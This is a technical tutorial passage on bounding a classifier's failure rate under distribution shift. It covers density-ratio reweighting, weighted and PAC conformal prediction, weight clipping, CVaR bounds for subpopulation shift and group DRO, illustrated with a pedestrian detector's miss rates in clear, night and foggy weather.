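The standard setting also assumes that Q does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this with feedback covariate shift, in which the calibration data influence the target distribution. That would happen if a manufacturer used the calibration errors to choose which routes the car may drive.

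### The reweighted failure rate

Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of the inputs under P and Q. Because r(x) is the same under both,

Q(failure) = ∫ q(x) r(x) dx = ∫ p(x) w(x) r(x) dx = E_P[w(X) · 1{failure}],

where 1{failure} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The engineer multiplies each recorded failure by the ratio of its input and averages over the nominal data. For the northern country, with the weather condition recorded as part of the input, a test set of 1,000 encounters gives:

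| Condition | Encounters | Misses | w | Weighted encounters | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 8 | 0.25 | 200 | 2 |
| Night | 150 | 6 | 4 | 600 | 24 |
| Fog | 50 | 6 | 4 | 200 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | | 1,000 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 misses per 1,000 encounters, which is the true 5.0%. The KL ball gave 38% for the same shift. A known ratio reduces the ambiguity set to a single distribution, so none of the conservatism from impossible distributions or inflated radii remains. (If the engineer knows only that w never exceeds B, the set contains many distributions and the bound is a worst case over them.)

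The remaining error is sampling error, which weighting increases. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 1.4 percentage points, whereas 1,000 encounters recorded in the northern country would give 0.7 points. Half of the weighted misses come from six events in fog.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee of split conformal prediction by replacing the uniform rank of the new score with a weighted one. For a new input x and a coverage target of 1 − δ, the engineer:

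1. computes the scores of the n calibration encounters as before;
2. computes the ratio w(Xᵢ) of each calibration input and the ratio w(x) of the new one;
3. divides each ratio by the sum of all n + 1, so that they become probabilities;
4. places the probability of each calibration encounter on its score, and the probability of the new encounter on infinity;
5. takes as the threshold the smallest score at which the running total of probability reaches 1 − δ, and reports every label whose score does not exceed it.

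When all the ratios are equal, this is the ordinary procedure. The division in step 3 cancels any constant factor in w, so w needs to be correct only up to such a factor.

In the earlier distance-interval example, with 99 calibration encounters and δ = 0.1, suppose that 79 encounters are in clear weather, 15 at night and 5 in fog, and that the largest errors all come from night and fog. The ordinary threshold is the tenth-largest error. With the northern ratios, the calibration weights sum to 79 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 99.75. A new encounter at night adds 4, for a total of 103.75. At most a tenth of this weight, about 10.4, may lie above the threshold. The new encounter's infinite score uses 4 of that, which leaves room for one night or fog error, so the threshold is the second-largest error. For a new encounter in clear weather, it is the third-largest. The new image therefore affects the interval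 through its density ratio as well as its distance estimate.

By the same arithmetic, if w(x) exceeds about 11, the infinite score alone has more than 10% of the probability, so the interval is infinite. This limit grows in proportion to the size of the calibration set.

The proof conditions on the unordered collection of all n + 1 encounters and finds the probability that each is the new one. These probabilities would be equal without a shift. Under the shift, the joint density with encounter i in the last place is the product of all the nominal densities times w(xᵢ). The product is the same whichever encounter comes last, so encounter i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ). The new score therefore follows exactly the weighted distribution of steps 3 and 4, and it falls at or below that distribution's 1 − δ quantile with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting the unknown new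 score to infinity in that distribution does not affect whether the actual score exceeds the quantile.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables. They resampled the test inputs so that the true density ratio was an exponential function of two variables, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. On average, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of test points, and intervals weighted by the true ratio covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between trials for the weighted intervals than for ordinary intervals without a shift.

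This guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds on average over inputs. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) extends methods that favour calibration points near the new input so that they handle covariate shift. Its coverage guarantee for each input is asymptotic, and exact coverage for each input is generally impossible with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution.

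### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

An engineer seldom knows w, but a classifier can estimate it without any target labels. The engineer pools nominal and target inputs, marks each by its origin, and trains a classifier to output the probability c(x) that input x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (number of nominal inputs / number of target inputs) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 images from each side, the pool contains 150 nominal night images and 600 northern ones. The best classifier that sees only the weather gives a night image a probability of 600/750 = 0.8 of being northern, so the odds are w = 0.8/0.2 = 4. It gives a clear-weather image a probability of 0.2, so w = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

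Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the aerofoil ratio in this way with logistic regression and with random forests, and both gave average coverage of 91.0%. Logistic regression had an advantage because its formula matched the true ratio. The random forest sometimes output a probability of exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so they clipped its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The random forest's intervals were more variable and occasionally much longer.

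How much coverage an estimate ŵ can lose depends on its average error. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, restates a bound by Lei and Candès. If w and ŵ both have mean 1 under P, average coverage falls below its target by at most

½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

This is the total variation distance between the true target and the target that ŵ implies, which also appears in the result of Cai and colleagues. Suppose the engineer estimates the northern mix as 30% clear, 55% night and 15% fog when it is really 20%, 60% and 20%. The distance is 0.10, so the bound allows a loss of 10 points. The miss rate computed from the wrong mix is 4.3%, only 0.7 points below the true rate.

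The bound is loose because it counts every error in the weights, including errors unrelated to failure. Pournaderi proves that only the part of the error that correlates with the score affects coverage. In a simulation with five input variables, logistic regression produced total variation errors between 0.02 and 0.06, but the largest resulting error in the score distribution was between 0.002 and 0.005. A kernel estimate, which smooths each sample into a density and divides the two, had a total variation error of 0.19 and a score error of 0.003. It was still useless for a certificate because the estimated ratio reached 36, while the true maximum was 4.07. This made the allowance for sampling error larger than the permitted failure rate of 10%.

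### What the bound B buys

Heavy weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, gives the effective sample size as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is close to n / E_P[w²] for large n, because w has mean 1 under P. They checked the rule by running the ordinary method without a shift on a calibration set of that reduced size. The spread of coverage closely matched the spread of the weighted method.

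A bound on the ratio limits the damage. Since weighting by w turns an average under P into an average under Q, E_P[w²] = E_Q[w], and an average of w cannot exceed its maximum B. The effective size is therefore at least n/B. In the northern country B = 4 and

E_P[w²] = 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25,

so 1,000 calibration points count as about 308. The quantity E_P[w²] is also 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence of the shift, which was 1.125. The ratio's unevenness, which set the radius of the chi-squared ball, thus costs precision under covariate shift instead of widening the set of permitted failures.

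The standard errors above imply that the estimate of the miss rate itself is only about as precise as one from 250 northern encounters. The rule of thumb ignores which encounters are misses, and here nearly all the weighted misses carry the maximum weight of 4.

Pournaderi derives this dependence exactly for large samples and bounds it for finite ones. The effective calibration size for a coverage guarantee is roughly n divided by the average of w over the share δ of target inputs where w is largest. In the northern country, 80% of encounters have a ratio of 4, so that average equals B and the effective size is 250. The average can be far below B when high ratios are rare. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the nominal data and 1.05% of the target. The maximum ratio is 21, but the average over the top 5% of the target is 5.2. A calibration set of 20,000 then has an effective size of nearly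 4,000, whereas dividing by the maximum ratio would give about 950.

Pournaderi also proves a lower limit on this cost. Once n is large enough, every rule that sets a single threshold will, for some distribution of scores, miss its coverage target by at least

√(E_P[w²] · δ(1 − δ) / n) / (4√2)

with probability at least 1/4. No cleverer choice of threshold can therefore remove the dependence on E_P[w²].

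### Guarantees for one calibration set

Weighted conformal prediction also averages its guarantee over calibration sets, but a manufacturer has only one set. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee states that the failure rate is below its limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, obtain such a guarantee by rejection sampling. They keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/B, so the kept examples are an exact sample from Q. They can then apply the Clopper-Pearson bound, a binomial confidence limit, to these examples.

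For the northern country, w/B is 1 at night and in fog and 1/16 in clear weather. Out of 1,000 encounters, the procedure keeps about 50 clear, 150 night and 50 fog, matching the northern mix. These roughly 250 encounters include 12 or 13 misses, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 8%. The KL ball gave a limit of 42% at the same confidence.

When w is uncertain, Park and colleagues use an interval for each weight. They group the examples into ten bins by the output of a classifier that separates nominal from target inputs, and bound the density ratio in each bin under a smoothness assumption. In the worst case, every failure has the largest weight in its interval and every success has the smallest. They also test a cruder method, which calibrates on P with the permitted failure rate divided by B. This is sufficient because the failure rate under Q is at most B times the rate under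 P.

They ran these methods on images with a failure limit of 10% and a required confidence of 99.999%. The sketches and infographics below come from DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in six visual styles, and the calibration data for those rows mixed all six. In the last row, the calibration data were clean ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes, and the targets were corrupted versions. Each cell gives the average share of true labels missed, then the average number of labels in the set.

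| Target | No correction | Weighted conformal | Limit divided by B | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13 | 11.6%, 19 | 2.0%, 142 | 7.8%, 40 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36 | 11.4%, 165 | 0%, 345 | 7.8%, 216 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 12.7%, 9 | 11.1%, 67 | 0%, 1,000 | 6.1%, 36 |

Weighted conformal prediction removed most of the excess failures, but its average failure rate still exceeded the limit because its weights were estimates. Dividing the limit by B often produced sets containing every label. The sets of Park and colleagues met the limit and were much smaller, but at 216 of 345 labels they were still too large to be of much use. Even correct weights could not make up for the underlying classifier, which was wrong on 71% of infographics.

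Rejection sampling discards data, and two analysts with the same calibration set can get different answers. Pournaderi instead keeps every example with its weight and raises the coverage target by an explicit margin. In simulations with a 5% failure limit and 95% confidence, neither method was always better:

- Under a smooth shift with B between 1 and 6 and 2,000 calibration points, rejection sampling gave intervals 5–12% wider than weighting without a margin, and Pournaderi's best margin 7–16%.
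- With the rare subgroup above and 20,000 calibration points, the increases were 7.8% for rejection sampling and 4.8% for the weighted method. At 2,000 points they were 36.8% and 19.2%.

Weighting without a margin missed the target on about half of the calibration sets, so most of this extra width is needed for the stronger guarantee.

### Very large ratios

All the results above weaken as B grows, and many ratios have no upper bound at all. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, replace w with min(w, B) for a chosen cap B and correct for the mass that clipping removes. That mass is

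E_P[max(w(X) − B, 0)].

At B = 1, the correction for clipping the density ratio at B equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the same correction that ordinary conformal prediction needs over a total variation ball of that radius. The weights still matter because clipping leaves ratios below 1 unchanged. As B rises, the correction shrinks and the variance grows. Once B reaches the largest ratio, the method is full reweighting.

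In their example, inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and w(x) = 1/(2√x). The second moment of w is infinite, so the usual effective sample size, as a fraction of n, tends to zero. Yet clipping w at B removes only 1/(4B) of the target mass. A cap of 5 lowers coverage by 5 points, whereas ignoring the shift can lower it by 25. Clipping suits shifts in which very large ratios cover little of the target. In the northern country, a cap of 2 removes 40% of the target mass because most of that country has a ratio of 4.

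Wang and Goel learn the clipped ratio directly by least squares and estimate the missing mass from unlabelled nominal inputs. They then raise the coverage target by that mass plus 5ε, where ε bounds the average error of the learned ratio. If the family of ratios they search contains the true one, coverage reaches its target with high probability and exceeds it by at most twice the clipped mass plus 12ε. The number of labelled examples needed grows like B²/ε². The number of unlabelled examples grows faster, like B⁴/ε⁴ for nominal inputs and B²/ε⁴ for target inputs, so doubling the cap B can require 16 times as many nominal inputs.

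One test of the method used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, with different locations for calibration and testing and an 80% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction had average coverage well below the target. The clipped method had the most consistent coverage over 30 trials. With caps of 40 and 80, however, coverage again dropped significantly below the target.

Another response is to make no prediction where calibration data are missing. Kernel mean matching weights the nominal inputs, with a cap on each weight, so that each function in a rich family of smooth functions has nearly the same average over the weighted nominal inputs as over the target inputs. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) bounds the coverage error by a multiple of the remaining mismatch, plus an approximation error, plus a term proportional to 1/√(effective sample size). Its selective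 version also chooses which target inputs to keep, and guarantees coverage only for those.

They tested it on five molecular datasets, with the 15% of molecules furthest from each dataset's centre as the target. The average gap between actual and intended coverage was 0.140 for a kernel density estimate on eight features, 0.113 for kernel mean matching and 0.063 for the selective version. Most of the improvement came from setting aside half of the target molecules. A chemist can send those molecules to the laboratory, but a car that sets aside half of its foggy images needs another way to stay safe, such as slowing down.

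Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating w as a separate step. For any function h of the input,

E_P[(h − w)²] = E_P[h²] − 2E_Q[h] + E_P[w²].

The last term does not depend on h, and the engineer can estimate the other two from unlabelled images from the two sides, so she can pull h towards w without computing w. Joshi and colleagues fit a threshold that varies with the image. Their objective adds a penalty built from these two terms to a loss that is minimised by a quantile of the score. At the minimum, the slope of the objective in the direction of w is zero, which implies the required coverage under Q. The guaranteed coverage falls in proportion to the average distance between w and the closest function in the chosen family. For a fixed penalty, the sampling errors in the guarantee shrink with the fourth root of the sample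 sizes, so halving them takes 16 times as much data. The constants do not depend explicitly on the number of features.

On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from 51 experiments, they calibrated on 13 experiments and tested on another, in 14 combinations. Coverage deviated from 90% by an average of 1.6 percentage points with their method, 4.0 with weighted conformal prediction, 5.3 with the f-divergence ball of Cauchois and colleagues, and 5.4 with no correction. The methods produced prediction sets of similar size.

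### Images, features and condition labels

Ratios between image distributions are often enormous because many small differences multiply. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent Gaussian features, and each one's mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each feature multiplies E_P[w²] by only e^0.01, but together they multiply it by e^10, or about 22,000. It then takes about 22,000 calibration images to provide as much information as one target image. A good classifier could tell the two sources apart 94% of the time, although the shift might make no difference to the detector. A new camera sensor can be even worse, because if its noise pattern identifies every image, the two sets of images do not overlap at all.

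If the northern country differs only in its mix of weather conditions, every image is at most four times as likely there, because no condition is more than four times as likely. Very large ratios come from other things that change with the country, such as buildings, road markings and cameras, and from errors in estimating the ratios.

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way round this when a low-dimensional variable Z drives the shift. If Q changes the distribution of Z but not that of X given Z, then the ratio for the pair (Z, X) is

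Q(Z) P(X | Z) / (P(Z) P(X | Z)) = Q(Z) / P(Z),

and the image distribution cancels. With Z as the weather, the engineer needs three shares instead of a function on millions of pixels. A thousand target images with weather labels give each share to within about 3 points at 95% confidence. Learned features offer a middle course, and Park and colleagues recommend them for stabler weights. In the molecular experiments, density estimates on eight features beat estimates on 64 in all five datasets.

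However, weights based on Z are valid only if the failure rate given Z stays fixed, whereas weights based on the image need it to stay fixed only given the image. Suppose that a fifth of the fog encounters in the test data are in dense fog, with a 32% miss rate, and the rest are in light fog, with a 7% miss rate, which gives the 12% in the running example. If half of the northern fog is dense, the true overall miss rate in the north is 6.5%, but weights based on the label "fog" still give 5.0%. This estimate is too low because the label does not distinguish dense fog from light fog, even though the detector's behaviour on each image has not changed.

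Splitting the label into light and dense fog, with density ratios of 2.5 and 10, corrects the estimate but raises B from 4 to 10. Rejection sampling then keeps about 100 of the 1,000 encounters instead of 250. The effective sample size falls only from 308 to 270 by the rule of thumb, but the test set contains just ten encounters in dense fog. About three of them are misses, and they account for half of the estimated miss rate.

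A feature can omit anything that does not affect failure, because the reweighted rate, E_P[w(X) r(X)], depends on w only through its average at each level of r(x). Different road markings in the target do not matter if they do not make pedestrians harder to detect. An ideal feature would sort images by difficulty alone, but finding it requires knowing r(x). The engineer can learn r(x) only from labelled failures, and the test data contain just three in dense fog.

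## Subpopulation shift and conditional value-at-risk

Reweighting requires the density ratio for a specific target distribution. Before the car has driven in a new country, the manufacturer may have no images from there and know only that no kind of encounter will become more than B times as likely as in the test data. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution that respects this cap. Subpopulation shift describes the same set more plainly, using a minimum share α.

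### From a cap on the density ratio to a tail average

A distribution Q is a subpopulation of P with share a if P is a mixture of Q and some remainder Q′:

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) prove in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that Q has a share of at least α exactly when its density ratio w never exceeds 1/α.

Suppose first that Q is a subpopulation with share a ≥ α. The remainder cannot be negative, so aQ(A) ≤ P(A) for every event A. Hence Q(A) ≤ P(A)/α, and w is at most 1/α. For the converse, suppose that w ≤ 1/α with α < 1, and define

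Q′ = (P − αQ)/(1 − α).

Q′ has density (1 − αw)/(1 − α) relative to P. This density is non-negative because αw ≤ 1, and it integrates to 1 under P. So Q′ is a probability distribution, and P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′.

The cap B is therefore the reciprocal of the minimum share α. In the northern country the largest density ratio is 4, so its encounters are distributed like a quarter of the original ones. That quarter contains all the night and fog encounters and one in sixteen of those in clear weather.

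To find the worst case, one chooses weights w between 0 and 1/α, with mean 1, that maximise the weighted average loss E_P[wℓ]. For any number η,

E_P[wℓ] = η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α)·E_P[(ℓ − η)₊],

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The equality holds because w has mean 1, and the inequality because w is at most 1/α where ℓ exceeds η and adds nothing positive elsewhere. The two sides meet if η is the loss that marks off the worst share α of outcomes, w is 1/α above it and 0 below it, and any ties at η share the remaining weight. Therefore

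worst-case expected loss = min over η of { η + (1/α)·E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] }.

This is the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. Investors use CVaR to measure portfolio risk. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number.

For a yes-or-no loss with failure rate p, the expression in braces is η + (p/α)(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1. This is a straight line in η. If p < α it slopes upwards, so the minimum is p/α, at η = 0. Otherwise the minimum is 1, at η = 1. The worst-case failure rate is thus

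min(1, p/α).

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) bounds CVaR for any non-negative loss between the mean loss and the mean loss divided by the share. For a yes-or-no loss, CVaR equals the upper bound until it reaches 100%.

With p = 2% and a cap of 4, the bound is 8%, against 23%, 38% and 62% for the chi-squared, KL and total variation balls sized for the northern shift. It is lower because capping the density ratio at 4 for every outcome means failures can become at most four times as likely. None of this improvement comes from structure. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that the set is itself a ball, with the logarithm of the largest density ratio as its radius.

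### Which variables may shift

The 8% allows the worst subpopulation to consist of any outcomes at all, so it includes every miss in the test data whatever the weather. Duchi and colleagues call this the joint version. In the marginal version, w may depend only on a chosen variable Z, such as the weather or the image. Write r(z) for the conditional risk given Z = z. If r stays fixed, then

E_P[w(Z)·ℓ] = E_P[w(Z)·r(Z)],

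so the marginal worst case is the CVaR of r(Z). Averaging the loss within each value of Z can only lower the CVaR, so the marginal bound never exceeds the joint one.

If Z is the weather and the cap is 4, the worst quarter consists of all the encounters in fog (5% of the total), all those at night (15%) and some in clear weather (5%). Its miss rate is (5 × 12% + 15 × 4% + 5 × 1%)/25 = 5.0%.

| Cap B | Minimum share α | Joint: any outcomes | Marginal: weather conditions only |
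|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| None | None | 100% | 12% |

The marginal bound stops rising at B = 20, when the worst 5% of encounters is all fog. The joint bound keeps rising until B = 50, when the worst 2% is all misses. At a cap of 4, the worst mix of weather is exactly the northern country's, so the bound is tight. The hard winter's largest ratio is 3, and its true miss rate of 3.4% is slightly below the bound of 4.0%.

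A limit on how rare things may become can remove that difference. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that if w also has a positive lower limit, the worst case is a weighted average of the ordinary mean and a CVaR. In the hard winter, every condition remains at least 0.75 times as common. With w between 0.75 and 3, the worst case is 0.75 times the mean plus 0.25 times the CVaR at α = 1/9, or 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 7.6% = 3.4%. The same lower limit leaves the joint bound at 6%, because tripling the misses from 2% to 6% hardly changes the probability of a detection.

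The same arithmetic applies to prediction sets. To guarantee 90% coverage in every subpopulation that makes up at least a quarter of the data, the joint version requires calibration at 97.5%. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) instead guarantees coverage under reweightings from a chosen family, capped at K, where a larger K includes smaller subgroups. It cites a limit of Kd/(n + 1) on the coverage error, where d is the number of features that define the family and n is the number of calibration examples. With three weather conditions, a cap of 4 and 1,000 calibration encounters, the limit is 1.2 percentage points.

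### When the image determines the label

Letting Z be the whole image can cancel the benefit of the covariate assumption entirely, although it avoids having to decide which features matter. The benefit disappears, for example, when an annotator labels each scene by looking at the image, so that the label is a function of the image.

1. The detector's output is also a function of the image, so the image determines whether the detector fails.
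2. The conditional risk r(x) is therefore 1 on the images where it fails and 0 on all others.
3. The probability that r(X) = 1 is p, so r(X) has the same distribution as the loss itself.
4. CVaR depends only on that distribution, so the marginal worst case is min(1, p/α), the same as the joint one.

The worst Q makes every failing image 1/α times as likely. It changes the distribution of images but not that of Y given X, so it is a covariate shift. The bounds are again 8% with a cap of 4, 20% with a cap of 10 and 100% with no cap.

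KL and chi-squared balls behave in the same way, because their worst-case weights for failures and successes are now functions of the image. The KL ball that gave 38% for the northern country still gives 38% after the engineer discards every distribution that is not a covariate shift. The reweighted figure of 5.0% relied on a known density ratio, and when the ratio is unknown, assuming covariate shift does not lower the worst case.

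This can happen even when labels are not fully deterministic. If the images with any risk of failure make up at most a share α of the data, they all fit into the worst subpopulation, whose failure rate is again p/α. At a cap of 4, the covariate assumption therefore tightens the bound only if more than a quarter of all images carry some risk.

Duchi and colleagues consider the assumption of a fixed distribution of Y given X most appropriate for tasks in which people produce the labels from the inputs, but the assumption also rules out the least in those tasks. Even when labels are noisy, a finite test set usually contains each image only once, so the observed failure rate on each image is 0 or 1. Estimating a useful r(x) therefore requires a further assumption that links different images.

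### Smooth conditional risk

The assumption that Duchi and colleagues add is that similar inputs have similar risk. They start from the identity

E_P[(r(X) − η)₊] = max over h of E_P[h(X)(ℓ − η)],

where h gives each input a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the worst subpopulation includes it. The right-hand side uses only recorded losses, so nobody needs to know r. If h may be any function and no image repeats, the best h selects exactly the recorded losses above η, which leads back to the joint version. A smooth h cannot select one failing image without also selecting its neighbours. An isolated miss among many detections then adds little to the bound, while a cluster of misses counts almost in full.

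Restricting h can also make the result too low, because the true worst subpopulation may have sharp edges. Duchi and colleagues therefore replace the average excess over η with a larger quantity, such as its root mean square. This keeps the result an upper bound, but the bound can be very loose for rare failures. For the detector, with weather as the input, r known exactly and a cap of 4, the root-mean-square version gives 11.1%, which is higher than the 8% from the joint version, even though the joint version needs no smoothness. The method is designed for training, where a loose objective can still lead to a good model.

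The amount of data needed is another obstacle. In their main theorem for the root-mean-square version, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(d + 1)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of input variables. With ten variables, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. If one needs only a valid upper bound, the rate improves to n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much. Both results require a Lipschitz constant for r, which is as hard to obtain for camera images as with Wasserstein balls. When the image determines the label, r takes only the values 0 and 1, so it can have a Lipschitz constant only if a gap separates the failing images from the rest.

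Smoothness did help in the training experiments of Duchi and colleagues. One used 1,989 human ratings of how similar two words are. All methods had low average error, but on the hardest 5% or so of word pairs the ordinary model did little better than guessing. Joint robust training cut that error by nearly half, and marginal training cut it further. In another experiment, they predicted whether convicts in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend, and measured the error on the worse side of seven demographic splits. Joint training raised this error by between 1.2 and 10.9 percentage points. Marginal training, in the better of two smoothness settings, lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and raised it by 0.4 on the split by youth. (Their text reports the largest improvement for age, which does not match their table.)

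### A coarser variable

The other remedy is to let only a few variables shift. Duchi and colleagues describe this as a change of notation in which X contains the variables that may shift and Y contains everything else. With weather as the shifting variable, r takes the values 1%, 4% and 12% instead of 0 and 1, so the two versions differ in the table above.

As with reweighting by weather labels, this requires the miss rate within each condition to stay fixed. Suppose that all the clear-weather misses happen in low sun, which makes up 10% of all encounters and has an 8% miss rate. The worst quarter by weather and sun together is all the fog, all the low sun and two thirds of the night, with a miss rate of

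(5 × 12% + 10 × 8% + 10 × 4%)/25 = 7.2%.

The bound was 5.0% with the weather label alone. Adding sun angle to Z raises it to 8%, which removes nearly all of the benefit at this cap. Splitting fog into dense and light instead leaves the bound at 5.0%, because the worst quarter already includes all the fog.

If no hidden variable changes the conditional risk by more than δ, the CVaR given Z rises by at most δ. Duchi and colleagues also study this form of confounding. In the low-sun case δ is at least 7 points, so adding it would give a bound of at least 12%, and the joint bound of 8% would be the better choice.

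#### Holding part of the mix fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead restrict the shift by dividing the variables into fixed ones, whose distribution must not change, and shifting ones, whose conditional distribution given the fixed ones may change. The worst subpopulation must then contain the same share α of each stratum of the fixed variables, so the bound is the CVaR within each stratum, averaged over the strata.

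Suppose that parked cars partly hide a quarter of the pedestrians in every weather condition, and that the detector misses these pedestrians three times as often as the others. With a cap of 4 and the weather fixed, every pedestrian is partly hidden in the worst case, which doubles the miss rate to 4.0%. If weather and parked cars may both shift, the bound is 5.2%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that diagnoses sepsis, trained on data from one hospital and evaluated on 10,000 of its patients. They held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let doctors' ordering of a laboratory test vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at that hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst subpopulation in which 23% had the test made up 39% of the data. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its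 actual accuracy at the second hospital.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from a single comparison and they chose the 39% using the second hospital's ordering rate. There was also no guarantee that the real change would be close to the worst one. Thams and colleagues object that the worst conditional subpopulation may be an implausible change to the mechanism it is meant to represent.

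### Known groups

Hu and colleagues kept the shares of recorded groups within a ball, but the shares can also be left unrestricted. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, trains a model against the worst mixture of groups that this allows. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes, that mixture always puts all its weight on the worst group. For the detector, the bound is therefore 12%, the rate in fog (last row of the table above).

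Group DRO needs neither α nor a density ratio. However, it guards against even extreme mixes of groups, such as a country with permanent fog, and it protects only recorded groups. It also assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same in deployment. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) drops this last assumption. In one of its experiments, after the mix of education levels in census data changed, an ordinary model averaged 55% accuracy but reached only 8% on its worst group.

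As a training method, group DRO has a mixed record. Large networks can reach zero training error on every group and still fail on the worst group in testing. Sagawa and colleagues found that strong regularisation restores the benefit, as *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) recounts. They also add to each group's loss a margin that shrinks with the square root of the group's size. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses this adjustment with groups it estimates from the data. A large clinical study, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), found that none of the methods it tested consistently improved on ordinary training, either overall or for the worst subpopulation.

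Certifying a fixed model group by group is simpler, but each group needs enough data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests clinical decisions for the whole population and for each requested subgroup, at a confidence level strict enough that all the statements hold at once. A subgroup that fails its test gets no certificate, but the overall certificate stays valid. One subgroup had no errors in 42 cases, yet the upper limit on its error rate was 21.6%. At 95% confidence for that group alone, the limit would have been 6.9%.

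### Estimating the worst case from test data

For a joint bound, the engineer only has to divide the failure rate, or its upper confidence limit, by α. This magnifies the effect of label errors by the same factor. If wrong labels make 0.5% of encounters look like misses, they add 2 percentage points to the bound at a cap of 4. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) handles such errors in training by discarding a set share of the data, starting with the highest losses. In a certificate, that step would be safe only if the discarded records were errors, since genuine failures also produce the highest losses.

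A marginal bound over many variables is harder because nobody observes r(Z) directly. Two papers address this. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate the effect of a treatment on the subpopulation that benefits least. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, adapt the approach to the loss of a fixed model. Their procedure is as follows:

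1. Split the test data into folds and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train a second model that predicts the loss from Z.
3. Find the threshold that the predicted loss exceeds for a share α of encounters.
4. On the fold set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions, and correct it by adding 1/α times the average of (actual loss − predicted loss) × 1{prediction above the threshold}.
5. Repeat for each fold and average the results.

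The correction in step 4 makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the second model. Under regularity conditions, the estimate converges at the usual √n rate even if the second model's rate is only slightly faster than ∛n.

If the threshold is exact, the predictions in step 4 cancel, leaving the actual average loss among the encounters that the second model ranks worst. No subpopulation of that size can have a higher loss than the true worst one, so in large samples a ranking error can only make the estimate too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety certificate. In the low-sun example, a second model that does not account for the sun gives 5.0% when the true worst case is 7.2%. Li and colleagues also prove finite-sample bounds, but these contain an unspecified constant, so an engineer cannot compute them.

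The regularity conditions require r(Z) to vary continuously around the threshold, which fails when Z is one of three weather conditions. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle such cases by adding a little random noise to the predictions. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) explains that if few outcomes have losses near the threshold, a tiny change in the data can make the threshold jump. The bound barely moves, but the description of the worst subpopulation may change. Li and colleagues also argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is not properly corrected because it treats the threshold as a separate estimated quantity. If they are right, the confidence intervals in the sepsis study are unreliable.

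#### How much data a small share needs

Jeong and Namkoong derive the lowest variance σ² that any regular estimator of the worst-case effect can achieve in large samples. A test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power then needs about 6.2σ²/ε² examples to detect a margin of ε. By the same calculation, if the detector's miss rate is one percentage point below a limit, showing that it is below the limit takes about 1,200 encounters without a shift and about 12,000 for the worst quarter by weather. A factor of 4 comes from using only a quarter of the data, and the rest comes from the higher miss rate in that quarter.

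No estimator of CVaR can avoid the dependence on α. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least the order of 1/√(αn). *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives certificates for randomised models over recorded subgroups with a similar dependence, since their margin for sampling error grows as either α or the size of the subgroups falls.

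#### What the estimates show in practice

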